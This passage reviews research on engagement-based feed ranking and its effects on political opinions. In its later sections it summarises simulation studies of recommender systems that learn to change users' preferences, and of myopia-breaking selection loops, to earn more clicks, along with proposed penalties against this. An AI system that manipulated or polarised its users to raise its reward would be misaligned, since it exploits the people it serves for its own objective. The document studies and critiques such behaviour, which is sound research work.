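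Some researchers record only which posts appear, some ask people how they feel while they read, and some ask weeks later what they think about politics. Ranking clearly affects which posts people see and how they feel in the moment. Researchers have found an effect on opinions in some experiments but not in others.

### The posts that ranking selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Each person's chronological tweets served as the comparison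 for their ranked ones, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to use either feed.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how much ratings normally vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each, and people felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17.

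To check whether people wanted the angry tweets that the ranking showed them, Milli and colleagues asked participants whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Participants slightly preferred the ranking's choices overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

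The researchers also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by those answers to simulate a feed built on stated preferences. This feed was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When asked, people may well choose a more comfortable feed over a fairer one, though with only about twenty tweets to choose from, there may have been few civil ones from opponents.

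The main weakness of this study is that it surveyed people's reactions only straight after they read each tweet, and those reactions may have faded within the hour. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has already shown them.

A longer trial took place on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders write ranking algorithms. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, a study led by William Brady of Northwestern University, randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026),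 the engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content, and made people worse at judging what political behaviour others consider normal. The other two feeds still gave people a positive experience.

Referees who reviewed the plan Brady submitted before the trial raised some good objections. Participants would be using new, anonymous accounts with none of their friends on them, which isn't how most people use social media. One referee thought that groups of about 530 were too small to detect an effect on hostility between parties. The same referee noted that someone whose feed is full of hostile posts could sensibly report that such posts are common in their network, and that this wouldn't be a misperception. The final sample was somewhat larger than planned, but the objection about accounts still applies.

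### Turning X's algorithm on

The best evidence that a deployed feed algorithm can change political opinions comes from X. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reported an experiment from the summer of 2023. The researchers randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the trial, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

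| Outcome (effects in standard deviations) | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. These shifts are modest, but large for seven weeks of a slightly different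 feed. Neither switch made people more attached to a party or more hostile to the other one.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithmic feed contained a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11% compared with 27%) and a larger share from political activists (27% compared with 22%). People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same posts.

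This explanation is plausible, but the people in the two halves of the experiment differed. Anyone on the chronological feed in July 2023 had chosen it, and these users were older, better educated and more interested in news. The researchers reweighted the data to correct for such differences, and the results held. They couldn't correct for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to avoid the algorithm and to react more strongly to it. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with little effect on Democrats.

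How much of the conservative tilt came from optimising engagement is also unclear. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the algorithm did favour popular material. But Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months, and the researchers allow that the effects depend on an owner's preferences. They also cite an earlier study, however, that found a tilt towards right-wing content on Twitter long before Musk bought it. The experiment shows how X's algorithm affected people, but not how much of that effect any engagement-ranked feed would have had.

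### Moving hostile posts up and down

Another way to test a feed is to leave the platform's algorithm running and change one thing about what it shows. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this on X, without the company's help, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. The study was published in Science, as Scimex reported in *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model scored every political post on eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and about one post in ten met that threshold.

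The trial ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. Participants used their normal feed for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down, added more of them at random positions, or changed nothing. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that a shift of this size equals about three years' change in partisan dislike in the United States.

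The experiment also affected people's moods, but only briefly. In short surveys placed in the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 in people who saw more. By the day after the experiment ended, neither group reported emotions detectably different from those of its comparison group.

The estimates are imprecise, and the range for the 2.1-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06. The effects were about the same size in both arms, even though the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% in one and raised it by only 23% in the other. With estimates this imprecise, the similarity may be chance. The participants were all partisans who used X on a computer and already saw a fair amount of politics, and the final survey came one day after the trial.

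A much larger experiment suggests that the effect isn't limited to one week on X. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings. The alternative rankings changed what people saw on three platforms at once for six months around the 2024 election, and on average they lowered hostility between parties. Both this trial and the one by Piccardi and colleagues tested the effect of reordering feeds that engagement ranking had produced, not the effect of engagement ranking itself.

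### The 2020 election studies

The best-known evidence against an effect on opinions comes from Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), academics working with Meta moved a random sample of consenting American users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts. Their political attitudes and hostility towards the other party didn't change detectably.

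Two companion experiments on Facebook reduced posts from politically like-minded sources and removed reshared posts, respectively. Neither changed political attitudes, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess. Facebook's own data scientists had blamed reshares for spreading divisive posts, so the reshare result casts doubt on the assumption that such posts must worsen people's political attitudes.

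Meta worked under fairly strict terms, though its involvement made some people suspicious. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, explains that Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and that the academics had the final say over what they published. AlgorithmWatch's *Op-Ed on questionable Meta study* made a different criticism, that the researchers had relied on people's own reports of their attitudes over a short period. That applies to nearly every experiment of this kind, including those that did find effects.

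The more serious criticism concerned the trial's timing. In the letter *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The comparison group therefore used an unusually restrained algorithm for part of the trial, which the original paper had not reported. Using a different set of Meta's data, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources on the ordinary feed fell by about 24% after the election. Science, which had published the original paper, ran an editorial alongside the letter to qualify the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal article excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

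The original study found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the algorithmic feed's share by 24% for the whole trial, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown a share about 22% lower than the chronological feed's (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). This is a rough estimate, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and about six weeks of the trial came before the election.

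Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 paper had already warned that results might differ under another ranking system, which partly answers their criticism. They studied what people saw and did not show that attitudes would have changed in a normal year. I still read the null result more narrowly than the headlines suggested, as showing only that switching off a partly restrained algorithm for three months, at the height of an election that most people already had firm views about, did not detectably change those views.

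### How much comes from the users themselves

People who watch extreme videos may have found them without recommendations. Milli and colleagues note that studies of YouTube found viewers of extreme political content often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although researchers had earlier suspected the site's recommendations of leading people down "rabbit holes" to it.

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024), Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues estimated how YouTube's recommendations affect partisan viewing. They had bots replay the viewing histories of real people, so that YouTube treated each bot as that person. Some bots then kept watching what the person watched next, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content on average,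 and the gap was widest for the heaviest partisan viewers. The researchers concluded that what people watched mostly reflected their own preferences, at least after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

This is strong evidence that YouTube wasn't pushing moderates to the extremes in those years, but it can't show where users' preferences came from. A bot has no opinions to change, and the person it copied may have acquired some tastes from years on YouTube before the study began, which the researchers then counted as that person's own.

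Users' habits can also push a ranking towards the extremes, even if no user intends it. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues built a small news site to isolate this mechanism. Participants saw ten articles about one event, each with a political label, clicked on one, and reported whether they would like or share it. Those responses changed the order of articles for the next participant.

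The researchers randomly assigned 1,534 Americans to one of two ranking settings for each of four topics. In the neutral setting, each click added one point to an article's popularity, and every reader saw the same list. In the other, a like or share added 100 more points, and only clicks from a reader's own political group counted towards that reader's list. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers in this second setting clicked about 20% more often on extreme articles from their own side, mostly in place of centrist ones. For right-leaning readers, extreme-right articles moved up the list from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

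In an earlier experiment on the same site, people with extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked on, compared with 30 to 40% for everyone else. With 1 point per click and 100 per like, a click from an extreme reader adds an average of 1 + 0.5 × 100 = 51 points, while a click from someone who likes 35% of articles adds 36. Extreme readers therefore have more influence over what their side sees. Each step up the list made an article about 9% more likely to be clicked, so position alone made the top article roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the tenth, and moderate readers clicked on what extreme readers had promoted.

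That formula doesn't predict anyone's behaviour or model their weaknesses. But the experiment measured clicks, not opinions, and the conditions were artificial, since participants had to click on exactly one article and nobody was really sharing anything. The trial also changed likes and personalisation together, so only the researchers' simulations separate their effects. In those simulations, personalisation did more to drive the two sides apart.

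Division can arise even without a recommender that learns what each user will engage with. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a minimal social network with no such recommender. Its users were language models playing people with different politics, and they could post, repost and follow each other. They still sorted themselves into partisan clusters, a few accounts got most of the attention, and the more polarised voices spread furthest. The researchers tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, but the improvements were modest and some remedies made things worse.

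If reposting and following are enough to divide people, then removing engagement ranking won't bring them back together, which may be part of why the chronological feeds had so little effect. But I put limited weight on this simulation, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about how partisans behave online and may have simply reproduced the stereotype.

### Why the results differ

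Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. Neither the X experiment nor the Meta one found that switching to a chronological feed affected hostility between parties. The X experiment also measured opinions on matters in the news that summer, such as the Trump investigations, and this is where it found effects. The researchers' summary in the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that such opinions may shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change.

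It also matters whether an experiment turns ranking on or off. Meta's experiment turned it off for people who had used it for years and had chosen their friends, pages and groups partly from what it showed them. Turning ranking off on X had no effect either. If most of the effect comes from first exposure, experiments on long-standing users will miss it, and Facebook has hardly any other users to study.

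Testing a chronological feed is also a poor way to test the removal of hostile posts. On Facebook, the chronological feed showed people less uncivil content but more political content and more untrustworthy content, and these changes may have pushed attitudes in opposite directions. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they suspected of doing harm, so it isn't surprising that they found an effect on hostility when less targeted changes did not.

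None of these trials measures how ranking changes what people post. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of posts would be hostile on a platform that had never ranked by engagement, and that ranking doubles the hostile share of what people see. Writers notice, and the hostile share of all posts rises to 15%. A trial that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed compares 30% with 15% and finds a gap of 15 points, but the full effect of ranking is the 20 points between 10% and 30%. The trial underestimates the effect because its chronological users still read posts written for the ranked majority, such as those of the Polish party that said it had turned negative to suit Facebook's formula. Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own study and Meta's.

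The invented figures are based on the assumption that writers respond to a ranked feed by becoming more hostile. They might also respond by making funnier videos. Nobody has run the experiment needed to find out, which would have to switch ranking off for a whole country or a self-contained community and wait to see how writers change what they post.

### Influence and manipulation

These experiments establish that feed ranking influences people and can do so with very little intelligence. Whether it manipulates them depends on how the influence works, which most of the studies weren't designed to determine.

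Milli and colleagues found a gap between the political tweets that ranking chose and the ones people said they wanted, which is the nearest thing to evidence of bypassed judgement. On the account of Pepp and her co-authors, a ranking is manipulative if it favours certain posts partly because they get round people's judgement, and this seems to happen when someone keeps reading posts they would rather not see. But the gap was small, and across all tweets people slightly preferred the ones ranking chose. People can also have good reasons to read things they don't enjoy, as when someone dislikes every post about a war but thinks they ought to follow it.

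*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform that ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform boosted these videos for a random group of users. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75%, and the group was still using the platform more for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers' explanation is that the recommender had underestimated some viewers' interest in celebrities, learned about it from their responses to the reminders, and then showed them more celebrity videos.

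No one planned this, and the system did not need to understand tiredness or self-control. Luo and colleagues describe it as an improvement in matching people with content they like, but a viewer who meant to be asleep by two might regret staying up to watch. The usage data fit both interpretations, as with the long video series, because the experiment measured how long people watched and not whether they were glad of it the next day.

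The X experiment looks more like indirect persuasion. Activists wrote posts, some readers found them convincing, and those readers then followed the activists. Each step could involve sound judgement. The algorithm's selection was hidden, however, because readers can't see which posts it leaves out. In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants reported noticing no effect on their experience of X. Influence that people don't notice meets one common condition for manipulation, but so does a newspaper editor's decision to drop a story without telling readers.

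There is also little evidence that platforms need hostile posts to keep people engaged. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reshares when they removed most of these posts, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones. This is consistent with what Facebook found when it stopped counting the angry emoji in its ranking. These results suggest that much of the hostility in ranked feeds is a by-product of promoting political posts and popular posts, which makes it harder to argue that the system promotes hostility because hostility engages people.

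No experiment on a live platform has tested the stronger claim that a recommender changes what people want because changed people are more profitable. A test would have to show that the shift in people's views made them more engaged. On X, people who moved to the algorithmic feed used the site more and became more conservative, but there is no evidence that the change in views caused the extra use. The algorithm also promoted entertainment, which could explain the extra use, and the change in views could have been a side effect.

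## Simulated recommender systems that learned to change their users

The claim that recommender systems change what people want because doing so is more profitable comes largely from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that the algorithms social media companies use to maximise clicks can get more of them by changing people's preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by showing people things they already like. He says people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so an algorithm that makes people more extreme will get more clicks.

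It is hard to test on a live platform whether a recommender changes its users' preferences, so researchers use simulations, where they can read those preferences directly. Quite simple programs learn to change simulated users to get more clicks later. Whether they do so depends mainly on how far ahead they optimise and on whether the researchers designed users who would click more after being changed.

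### The dispute over Russell's claim

Russell doesn't think changing users takes much intelligence. In a passage quoted in Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us*, he writes that the algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". According to the New Statesman, he has said that they have more power over what people take in than any dictator in history. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences and adds, "Not bad for a few lines of code".

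zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted that a sophisticated enough system would do this but doubted that any system was doing it already. Making people more predictable is hard, so the gain would probably disappear in the noise. It would also be small beside what the algorithm gains by simply serving people's present tastes. zdgroff distinguished changing a preference from supplying information, too. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel they had never heard of, they may watch dozens more of its videos without wanting anything new.

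Most of the replies offered reasons rather than evidence. A user called nora thought the pressure Russell describes would be strong if people's preferences are malleable and algorithms can detect this, and she thought both were likely true. Ozzie Gooen pointed to stories of relatives transformed by watching Fox News. He also doubted that anyone can cleanly separate preferences from information, since people's positions on abortion seem to involve both. zdgroff answered that news channels probably work through prolonged exposure. An algorithm would have to recommend a great many videos to have the same effect, and the clicks on those videos would add far more to its score than any slow change in the viewer.

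The strongest reply came from a user called reallyeli, who saw no reason to prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one. People click on extreme political content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, and they become more extreme as a side effect. Under both explanations, users see the same feed and end up with the same views. To tell them apart, reallyeli suggested asking whether training would still select the same content if that content had no effect on people's views, and guessed that it would. Another user, SamClarke, had argued that it doesn't matter whether the algorithm "intends" anything, and reallyeli's question doesn't depend on intent.

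Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was just as sceptical about recommender systems in general. When told that companies' incentive to spend billions on systems that maximise time on their platforms was an obvious reason for concern, he replied that this was enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude it was likely, and that the data he had seen did not favour it. Ivan Vendrov, who wrote about polarisation and addiction in 2019, later told Sentinel that "we still don't know if that's true".

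### What changes when a system looks further ahead

In the same thread, reallyeli proposed letting an algorithm choose between an item that people are likely to click on and a less clickable one that polarises them. In an example with invented numbers, users click on neutral items with probability 0.5. They click on one polarising item with probability only 0.3, but anyone who has seen it clicks on later items with probability 0.8.

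A system that maximises clicks on the next item never shows the polarising one, because it gets 0.3 clicks and the alternative gets 0.5. Over two items, however, showing the polarising one first gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks, compared with 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0. A system that maximises clicks over two items should therefore show it first, which changes the user.

Systems with no fixed end usually discount future clicks. A click one step away counts as γ of a click now, a click two steps away as γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The polarising item loses 0.2 clicks now and gains 0.3 at every later step. The later gains are worth 0.3 × γ ÷ (1 − γ) in total, which exceeds 0.2 when γ is above 0.4. In general, an item that loses c clicks now and gains g at every later step is worth showing when γ is above c ÷ (c + g).

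The system's intelligence doesn't change between these cases. It uses the same three probabilities and has no concept of polarisation. Its policy changes only because someone has changed the weight given to later clicks.

The formula also helps assess zdgroff's objection. If the polarising item raised the later click rate only from 0.50 to 0.51, it would take 20 later items to make up for the clicks lost by showing it, and γ would have to exceed about 0.95. The change would also be harder to detect. By the usual statistical standards, it takes roughly 40,000 users in each group to tell a click rate of 0.51 from one of 0.50, but only about 40 to tell 0.8 from 0.5. A large platform has enough users for either, so noise alone doesn't rule out Russell's claim. But a real system has to find such an item among millions, and the effect may need fifty exposures rather than one, so capability matters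 more there than in the toy example.

### The path through the user's opinions

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses causal influence diagrams, like the one described earlier for the video site, to show where this incentive comes from. The simplest diagram of a recommender contains only its recommendations, its records of what users clicked, and its rewards. It also has to include the user's opinions and interests, which affect what they click but which the system can't observe. In the paper's example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram also needs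 an arrow from each recommendation to the user's opinions and interests, because what people read can change their interests.

This means a recommendation can affect the user's opinions, and through them later clicks and the system's reward. Designers want the system to earn reward by finding articles that users will like, and presumably not by changing the users, but the reward is the same for both. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the second strategy user tampering. Tampering is possible here, but it increases the reward only if changed users click more, and even then a system may not learn to do it.

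They say a system exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. This is very close to the comparison reallyeli suggested. In the toy example, a system would never show the polarising item in such a world, so a system that shows it is tampering. But suppose users clicked on the polarising item with probability 0.6. Then any click-maximising system would show it whether or not it changed anybody, and by this definition that isn't tampering, although the users end up just as polarised. A ranking formula like Facebook's could do a lot of damage in this way without meeting the definition.

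### A recommender that polarised its users

To test whether a recommender would learn the tampering strategy, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated one that makes 30 recommendations in a row to one user. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and gets one point if the user clicks. It was trained on five simulated users. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user clicks with probability 0.3 on left-wing articles, 0.25 on centrist ones and 0.1 on right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist user clicks on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2.

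Each time the system shows users on the left or right an article from the opposing source, their probability of clicking on their own side's articles also tends to rise, up to a limit of 0.75. The researchers based this loosely on a 2018 study by Christopher Bail and colleagues, which found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

The recommender used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates how much total reward will follow from each action in each situation, then corrects the estimate using the results. The estimate for one step includes the estimate for the next, so credit for a late click gradually passes back to the recommendations that led to it. The discount factor was 0.999, which makes a click 30 steps away worth about 97% of a click now. The recommender's only data on a user were how many articles from each source it had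 shown and how many the user had clicked on.

The system learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed centrists centrist articles because the simulation had no way to change these users. The system used the same strategy on users it hadn't encountered in training, and it learned the strategy again each time the researchers retrained it.

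Showing the strong left user opposing articles first can produce more clicks overall. Suppose each opposing article multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1, a figure chosen only for illustration. Seven opposing articles then raise it from 0.4 to the limit of 0.75. Those seven get an expected 0.7 clicks and the 23 left-wing articles that follow get 17.25, for a total of about 18. Showing only left-wing articles gets 30 × 0.4 = 12.

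Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends at random for the first ten articles, then sticks with whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned a similar reward. They think this makes the tampering more worrying, since training kept finding the unsafe policy when a safer one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that forbidding the tampering would have reduced the reward only slightly. The crude policy still polarises users somewhat by accident, because about three of its ten random articles will come from the opposing source.

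The simulated opinions are also very simple. The paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and in the simulation all of them amount to three click probabilities. A real person could start clicking on more left-wing articles out of annoyance, without having changed their mind. Still, this is a clear case of a program with no model of human psychology learning to provoke simulated users and get more clicks as a result.

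### Short-sighted learners inside a selection loop

A natural precaution is to keep recommenders short-sighted by rewarding them only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this is on two very simple problems, in which a system can gain from looking ahead only by doing something its designer doesn't want.

In the first, a learner guesses two numbers each round. Both vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the second number raises the error on that number to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. The worse guess makes the next round easier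 to predict, much as showing a user an annoying article might make the user easier to predict.

Learners given only ordinary training passed this test. That training adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, and guessing 0.5 always increases that error. The researchers then added population-based training, which copies the best learners over the worst. With this addition, learners in large populations often failed, especially when the copying was frequent, because those that guessed too high had an easier next round and so scored better.

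The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. Agents trained to maximise only the current round's reward should therefore defect, and without the selection loop they almost always did. With the loop, they often learned to cooperate, which meant that here too they were pursuing long-term reward against their designers' intent.

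Q-learning also failed in 10 out of 30 runs, without any selection loop and with a discount factor of zero, though only when the researchers gave the agent a particular starting experience. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its previous move earns it a good score, which it wrongly credits to the current move. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will act as if only immediate reward mattered.

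Krueger and colleagues proposed a fix called context swapping, which runs many copies of the same environment and moves each learner to a different copy every round. If a learner sacrificed its score to make the next round easier, the benefit went to the next learner in that copy, so the sacrifice gave it no advantage in selection. Context swapping reduced failures to near the level of ordinary training in both tests, although agents in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

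The researchers' simulated news site had ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing people an article made them more interested in its topic, and people who disliked the top article became less likely to return. A small neural network predicted what each user would click on. Adding the selection loop made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and drove some types of user away faster. After a few hundred rounds, a single type of user usually dominated. Context swapping had no clear effect on these changes. The researchers think the method doesn't suit cases where copies of the site develop different audiences, since a learner that serves one audience well may serve another badly.

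Capability did matter on the news site. Among learners whose predictions were less than 60% accurate, those with the selection loop changed their users less than those without it. The loop produced more change for the same accuracy only above that level. Learners apparently had to predict fairly well before selection could pick out the ones that benefited from changing their users.

### Retraining and A/B tests

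Companies add a second layer of optimisation to their recommenders through A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a system to different groups of users and keep whichever does better on a chosen measure. Each version may be optimised only for the next click, but the company compares total activity over weeks, so it selects for longer-term effects too.

In the toy example, one version of the recommender could show only neutral items, while another, through some accident of training, opens with the polarising item. The second version gets fewer clicks in a test of one recommendation (0.3 against 0.5), but more in a test of 30 (0.3 + 29 × 0.8 = 23.5 against 15). The team sees that activity rose by more than half and launches the second version. This can happen without anyone knowing that users changed, and without any part of the system planning ahead.

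When a recommender is retrained, the new model learns from the clicks of people whom earlier versions have already changed, and it serves their new tastes as if they had always had them. This makes the changes hard to find in the data, but it doesn't reward the system for changing people.

Krueger and colleagues' tests used much stronger selection than most companies do. Selection did the most harm when the worst performers in a population of a hundred or a thousand learners were replaced every few rounds, whereas a company may compare a handful of versions over a month. But companies have people who study why a version won and try to build on it.

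A company could imitate context swapping by moving users between versions every day, so that no version benefits from its own effects on them. But it would then learn nothing about lasting effects, including some it should care about, such as whether people tire of the app and leave. Data from ordinary A/B tests could also show whether the winning versions win by changing people, but outsiders can't see that data. The OECD's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* concluded that the best methods for studying recommenders' effects on users are the ones companies use themselves, and that only companies have access to them.

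### Penalising changes in taste

If a short horizon isn't a reliable safeguard, a designer could instead give the system an incentive not to change its users. One proposal is to record a user's tastes at the start and reward the system for recommending what the user would have liked then. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who develops an interest in politics on their own would still get a feed based on their old tastes.

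Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues try to deal with this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) by estimating how people would have changed anyway. They train a neural network on ordinary records of what a platform showed people and what they chose, so that it can guess a person's tastes at the next step. They judge the guess by whether it predicts the person's next choice, which requires them to assume a rule that connects tastes to choices.

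To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it make a recommendation to a simulated person, have the network predict the person's choice, add that choice to the person's history, and repeat. A company could in principle do this before showing the new system to any real users.

The test represented simulated users' tastes as points on a circle. Almost all users start near 130 degrees. Users near 80 and 270 degrees choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. This builds Russell's point about predictability into the simulation. Over time, users adjust their tastes towards what they expect the system to show them.

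The researchers scored each recommender's engagement using three sets of tastes: those people ended up with, those they started with, and those they would have had after using a recommender that picks at random. They trained the penalised systems on all three scores, weighted equally.

| Recommender | Tastes they ended up with | Tastes they started with | Tastes after random feed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
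| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by moving users into one small region of the circle. By the standard of their original tastes, users gained nothing from this. The short-horizon system pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

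Adding the penalty to the long-horizon system kept people much closer to where they had started. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, and few companies would consider a drop of that size slight. The comparison with the ordinary short-horizon system is more encouraging, because the penalised system had only 8% less engagement. The penalised system's high total is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

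These figures assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers instead trained and scored systems with an estimated model of those changes, the penalised system still ranked higher. The model estimated that system's total at 15.15, close to the true figure of 15.52. It was much less accurate for the unpenalised system, which a company would most need to catch, estimating a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

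The deeper problem is deciding which changes to penalise. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users with versions of themselves who could see everything on the platform and choose freely. Those versions can't be observed, so the researchers use the random recommender instead and call the changes it produces "natural". But a random feed reflects whatever people have uploaded. If half the videos on a site promote miracle cures, about half of a random feed will too, and any change this causes in users' tastes would count as natural. In the simulation, the random feed did change simulated users' tastes, in the opposite direction from the other recommenders.

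A penalty of this kind also penalises good changes. Someone who discovers jazz or gives up a conspiracy theory because of recommendations has moved away from the natural path, just as someone radicalised by the system has. Krueger and colleagues similarly warn against preventing changes that come from good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues admit that their list of safe changes is incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems, but they defend it as a cautious default because current systems have no penalty for changing people. That seems a fair defence, but someone still has to decide which changes count as safe, and that decision isn't neutral even if the chosen path is called natural.

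### Users whom the researchers built to be changeable

All of these recommenders learned to change users in simulations where doing so was possible and rewarded. Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to react against opposing articles. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that users of their simulated news site change "by construction", and that they tested whether the selection loop increases the change. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives, and they say that not every real setting will be like that.

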